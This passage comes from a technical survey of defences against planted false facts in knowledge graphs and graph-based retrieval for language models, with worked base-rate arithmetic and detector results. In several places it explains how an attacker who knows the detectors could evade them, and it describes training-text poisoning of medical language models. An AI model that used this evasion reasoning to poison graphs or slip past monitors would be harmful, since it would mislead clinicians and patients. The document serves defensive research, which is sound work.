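Violations of disjointness are even more numerous. Doğan and Patel-Schneider counted 10,037,375 in August 2024, counting an item once for each rule it broke. They traced most of these to relatively few mistakes, finding 14,480 classes at the root of the violations. About 10,700 of those classes involved "gene", which Wikidata used for both a sequence of bases (information) and the physical molecule. Some rules were also wrong, such as one that prevented any vehicle from being both a watercraft and an aircraft, which excludes seaplanes.

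Wikidata does not enforce these disjointness rules. Separate programs report violations, and volunteers decide what to fix. The rules are ordinary statements in the graph, so an attacker who can edit facts may also be able to loosen a rule that a planted fact would violate.

Smaller and more formal collections have violations too. *xpSHACL* (2025) ran SHACL checks on 431 public ontologies, the vocabularies that define a graph's classes and relations, and found violations in 416. The most common violation was a property with too many or too few values (78,022 cases). Many of these violations are harmless, such as a class without a readable label.

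ROAR's planted facts have the right types, so they would not appear on the maintainers' list of type violations. Even if all 100 facts in its budget broke a rule, they would make up one in 60,000 entries on that list, assuming the medical graph had as many type violations as Wikidata. Nobody seems to have published a comparable violation rate for a large medical graph.

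## Methods for detecting planted facts

To find a planted fact like (Brenitol, treats, Marlow fever), a maintainer has to check more than the graph's rules, for example how well the triple fits its neighbours, which sources support it or who added it. All of this evidence is imperfect, and when planted facts are rare, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

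### The base-rate problem

If an attacker plants 100 facts in a graph of 5 million, a detector that catches 90% of the planted facts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will find 90 planted facts and raise 49,999 false alarms. About one alarm in 557 is then a planted fact. A curator who spent five minutes on each alarm would need more than two years of full-time work to check them all. For half of the alarms to be planted facts, the detector could wrongly flag only about one unplanted fact in 55,000.

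The same detector is much more useful when it has fewer facts to check:

| What the detector checks | Facts | Planted facts | Expected finds | Expected false alarms | Planted share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole graph | 5,000,000 | 100 | 90 | 49,999 | 0.2% |
| A batch of new facts | 50,000 | 100 | 90 | 499 | 15% |
| Facts retrieved for one poisoned question | 50 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 65% |

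Some of the triples a detector flags would be ordinary errors. These are worth fixing, but they also make planted facts harder to find. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports that about 26% of NELL, an automatically built graph, is wrong, or roughly 600,000 triples. If someone planted 100 false facts in NELL, even a perfect detector of false triples would list them among about 600,000 others.

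### Embeddings combined with rules

An early detector for biomedical graphs was BioGRER. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Biomedical Knowledge Graph Refinement with Embedding and Logic Rules*, designed it for a task they called "poisoning triplet detection". (This is a different Zhao from the one behind the attacks on embeddings and KG-RAG.) BioGRER combines TransE's plausibility scores with rules that count for or against a triple:

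plausibility = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), where f = Σ ± weight × number of times the rule applies

Supporting rules add to f. For example, "A interacts with B" is more plausible if the graph also contains "B interacts with A". Negating rules subtract from f. The most useful negating rule, the block rule, uses a chain of two facts to reject a third. If a gene produces one protein, and that protein interacts with a second protein, the gene probably does not produce the second. TransE and the other embedding models accepted a false triple of this kind about the gene MKRN3, but BioGRER rejected it.

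Training alternates between the two parts. The embeddings' predictions help set the rules' weights, and the rules' outputs become new training examples for the embeddings.

To test BioGRER, the researchers used part of a COVID-19 graph, with 3,000 nodes and 376,505 links, and generated random false triples. The test set had 5,000 of these and 5,000 true triples. BioGRER found 29.2% of the false ones, and 75.1% of the triples it flagged were false. Block rules contributed most to this performance. With them as the only rules, F1 was 40.9%, compared with 42.1% for the full system and 9.2% without any negating rules.

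BioGRER's 75.1% precision depends on half of the test set being false. The results imply that it wrongly flagged about 484 of the 5,000 true triples, or 9.7%. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would find 29 of 100 planted facts in a graph of 5 million triples and raise more than 480,000 false alarms.

The F1 of 7.4% that Zhao and colleagues report for TransE alone can't be right. The precision and recall they give would mean that TransE wrongly flagged about 5,590 true triples, but the test set contained only 5,000.

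The evaluation did not include an attacker who knew the detector and could avoid triples that a negating rule covers. A block rule applies only if the graph already contains the right chain of facts, so it would miss (Brenitol, treats, Marlow fever) if nothing else connected the drug to the disease.

### Why random false triples are easier to find

Random false triples are often absurd. Only 9% of the nodes in the medical graph that Scorpius attacked are diseases, so replacing the disease in a "treats" triple with a random node gives a node of the wrong type about 91% of the time. Real errors are more subtle. For instance, the test graph FB15k-237 lists the comedian George Lopez as a disc jockey.

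Liu, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Knowledge Graph Error Detection with Contrastive Confidence Adaption*, measured the difference. They made false triples in three ways and tested each kind separately:

- Random: replace an entity or the relation at random.
- Similar: replace the object with one that appears elsewhere with the same relation, favouring objects with similar descriptions.
- Predicted: use a wrong answer from TransE's top ten predictions for a triple held back from training.

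False triples made up 5% of each graph. The detectors ranked all triples by plausibility. The table shows what percentage of the least plausible 5% were false, which would be 5% with random guessing.

| Detector | FB15k-237: random | FB15k-237: similar | FB15k-237: predicted | WN18RR: random | WN18RR: similar | WN18RR: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 72.6% | 30.4% | 12.5% | 43.4% | 35.1% | 31.4% |
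| CAGED | 75.8% | 33.1% | 12.6% | 48.6% | 38.8% | 37.3% |
| KG-BERT | 67.4% | 33.6% | 19.9% | 80.6% | 63.3% | 59.9% |
| CCA | 76.8% | 45.3% | 24.0% | 80.7% | 65.7% | 54.5% |

CAGED uses only the graph's structure. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) explains that CAGED reduces the influence of doubtful triples during training, so that errors distort the embeddings less. KG-BERT uses the names and descriptions of the entities. Liu and colleagues' detector, CCA, uses both structure and text. It hides one end of a triple and tries to restore it, once from the descriptions and once from the neighbouring links. A triple looks suspicious if the restoration fails or the two kinds of evidence don't match.

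TransE did badly on the predicted triples because they had been selected as plausible using TransE itself. This is close to testing TransE against an attacker who knows the detector. Nobody tested CCA that way, yet its score on FB15k-237 still fell from 76.8% to 24.0%. Descriptions helped because they were not used to select the triples. An attacker who knew about CCA could look for a false triple that fits both the descriptions and the links.

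An operator who used CCA to flag the least plausible 5% of a graph of 5 million triples would get 250,000 alarms. If CCA worked as well as it did on the predicted triples in FB15k-237, those alarms would include about 24 of 100 planted facts.

A more recent detector compresses the graph instead. *Type Information-Assisted Self-Supervised Knowledge Graph Denoising* (2025) describes a model that finds a small set of basic triples, rebuilds the graph from them and the entities' types, and flags any triple missing from the rebuilt version. The method is meant for random noise, which doesn't follow from anything else in the graph, and not for an attacker who knows how it works. It could also flag a surprising true discovery, and it might miss a planted fact chosen for its plausibility.

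### Counting sources and settling conflicts

A maintainer can also check how many independent sources report a fact. Zhang and colleagues do a version of this in MedKGent, the graph that a language model extracted from PubMed, by storing with each triple the PubMed number of every supporting paper and the date of the latest one. The model extracted 8,922,152 triples, which merged into 2,971,384 distinct ones, an average of three extractions each.

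Three papers that each support a claim with a score of 0.7 give it a combined score of 0.973 if they are treated as independent evidence. If one paper mill wrote all three, the score should stay at 0.7. Similar wording might be a better clue to the common origin than shared authors, which would not reliably reveal it because the people who buy authorship may have no connection to each other.

A single forged abstract scores 1.0 if the model reads it the same way every time, which is more than those three papers combined. To judge how well supported a fact is, an operator should therefore count its sources separately.

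When papers give different relations for the same two entities, the model keeps one based on their scores and dates. A forged abstract can have both a recent date and a high score, so the model may replace the true relation with the forged one. The graph then no longer shows that the sources disagreed. Storing both relations with their sources would record the disagreement, but every system that uses the graph would then have to handle contradictions.

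Zhang and colleagues evaluated the accuracy of the extraction and the graph's usefulness for medical questions, not its resistance to forged abstracts.

Another option is to compare two graphs. Liu and colleagues mention CrossVal, which uses a human-curated graph to judge triples in a second graph. The comparison is only useful if the graphs have different sources. DRKG and Hetionet, for example, would agree on millions of triples because DRKG copied all of Hetionet's links.

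Systems that answer from documents can also limit how much any source affects the answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* describes a method that divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, answers the question from each group, and combines the answers. If three of seven groups contain poison, the four clean groups can still outvote them. The method's guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows how it works, provided the number of poisoned passages stays below a limit. The method offers little protection for a rare disease if a forged abstract is the only source on the question.

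### Monitoring edits

Wikidata's volunteers check new edits instead of searching the whole graph, and software helps them decide which to read first. Some false edits still reach users. In 2017, someone vandalised the entry for Bulgaria, and iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem were told it was the pop song "Despacito".

*Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) presented a classifier that caught 89% of vandalism while reducing volunteers' workload by 98%. The classifier relied heavily on information about the editor and only lightly on the edit's context.

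Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, gave more weight to the content of each change. Their system turns every change, including changes to triples, into a line of text. A multilingual language model estimates how likely editors are to reverse the change, and a second model combines that estimate with details such as the age of the account that made it.

The study used 4.8 million edits made by people between September 2021 and September 2023, and tested the system on the last three months, when editors reversed 6.2% of the edits in the data. To find 99% of the bad edits, volunteers would have to read 29% of all edits, compared with 55% under ORES, the existing system. To find 90%, they would have to read 9%, which for 1,000 edits means reading 90 to find about 56 of the 62 bad ones. More than half of the edits flagged for reading would therefore be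 bad, mainly because bad edits are far more common here than planted facts were in the example of 100 among 5 million.

These figures are better evidence of how well the system detects vandalism than of how well it detects carefully planted facts. The system learned from edits that people had reversed, so a false fact that nobody noticed counts as a good edit in its training data. The researchers also had an experienced editor judge 1,000 edits, then dropped those the editor was unsure about, which left 755. A plausible false claim about a drug could easily have been among those they dropped.

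Editors reversed 35% of removals and 29% of changes but only 11% of insertions, so adding a fact is the least suspicious kind of edit for an attacker to make. An attacker could also build up a good record on an older account before planting anything.

Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their published code and data to design edits that avoid detection, but they did not test such edits. Wikimedia has since begun using a model that predicts whether edits will be reverted. Its scores for new Wikidata edits went live in July 2026, at about five edits per second, according to the Wikimedia Phabricator engineering log *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*. Because the scores appear on a public stream, an attacker could make a few harmless edits and see how the model scores them.

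Most biomedical graphs have no public edit history, but their maintainers could compare each release with the previous one and check only the new facts. This would resemble the second row of the base-rate table, where 15% of alarms are planted facts instead of 0.2%.

### Checking facts at question time

HoG-GRAG, the step-by-step GraphRAG defence by Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues, checks the facts retrieved at each step for inconsistencies, so that a false fact does not affect the next step. Suppose a doctor asks about the side effects of the treatment for Marlow fever. If HoG-GRAG rejects the planted claim that Brenitol is the treatment, the system never looks up Brenitol's side effects.

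Checking so few facts largely avoids the base-rate problem when a question is poisoned. But most questions are not poisoned, and false alarms can make their answers worse. If a detector wrongly removes 1% of true facts and each question retrieves 50 facts, about 40% of ordinary questions lose at least one true fact (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Many of these losses would not change the answer, but a few might remove the only correct answer.

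An inconsistency also requires at least two conflicting facts. If Brenitol is the only treatment listed for a rare disease, there may be nothing at that step to contradict it. If Brenitol and Pexatril are both listed, the system still has to work out which is false. An attacker who knew about the checks could plant supporting facts for every step, much as GRAGPoison adds supporting entities around a false relation. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework* notes that researchers usually test defences against a fixed attacker, which shows whether a defence works as designed but not how robust it is.

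Filters that look for strange text are of little use when the attacker changes the finished index. Park and colleagues, who designed Hop-Decayed Influence, found that a perplexity filter missed at least 99.5% of their attack's changes and a defence based on rewording missed at least 99.1%. The altered summaries read normally because a language model wrote them, the added links joined entities that could plausibly be related, and the altered ranking scores were not text. Recalculating the scores from a trusted copy of the graph should reveal changes to them.

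### Language models as fact-checkers

An operator can ask a language model whether each triple is true. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) tested this on three real graphs. It evaluated models using their own knowledge, models with access to a collection of more than 2 million documents, and the combined verdicts of several models.

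The results were promising but not stable or reliable enough for use on real graphs. Adding retrieved documents helped inconsistently and cost more, and combining several models' verdicts did not consistently beat using a single model. Newer models may do better, at least on facts that were in their training data.

The benchmark covers the accuracy of existing graphs, not attacks by someone who knows which model will check the facts. Looking up evidence could even help such an attacker, because a search for "Brenitol" and "Marlow fever" may return the same forged abstract that the triple came from.

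Several models can also discuss a triple before they vote. *Harnessing Diverse Perspectives* (2025) describes one such system, MAKGED, and reports accuracy 10% to 20% higher than embedding methods. In one example, the agents consider whether a Huawei phone supports 5G. One agent points out that the graph lists the phone's network standard as 4G. Another objects that the phone is among the devices listed under 5G, but that listing may just be the same false triple, read from the 5G entry instead of the phone's. The agents had different views of the same data, so their evidence was not independent. The example involves an ordinary error, not an attack designed to win the agents' vote.

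### Screening a language model with a graph

Alber and colleagues used biomedical knowledge graphs to check language models' output. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a large collection of training text, and found that replacing 0.001% of the tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models matched clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

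Alber and colleagues report that their graph-based screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 of 85.7%. Its precision was therefore about 80%, so roughly one in five alarms was about harmless content. The share of false alarms would be higher in everyday use, where harmful statements should be less common than in a test.

The simulated attack targeted the training text, not the graph used to check claims. A planted fact in that graph could cause the screen to pass a false claim, and deleting a true triple could cause it to reject correct advice. One planted triple would hardly change the overall share of false claims caught, so routine tests would be unlikely to reveal it.

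If one forged paper entered both the model's training text and the screening graph, it might plant a false fact in the model and prevent the graph from flagging it. To lower that risk, an operator could build the graph from a small set of curated sources, keep it separate from the text used to train the model, and restrict who can change it.
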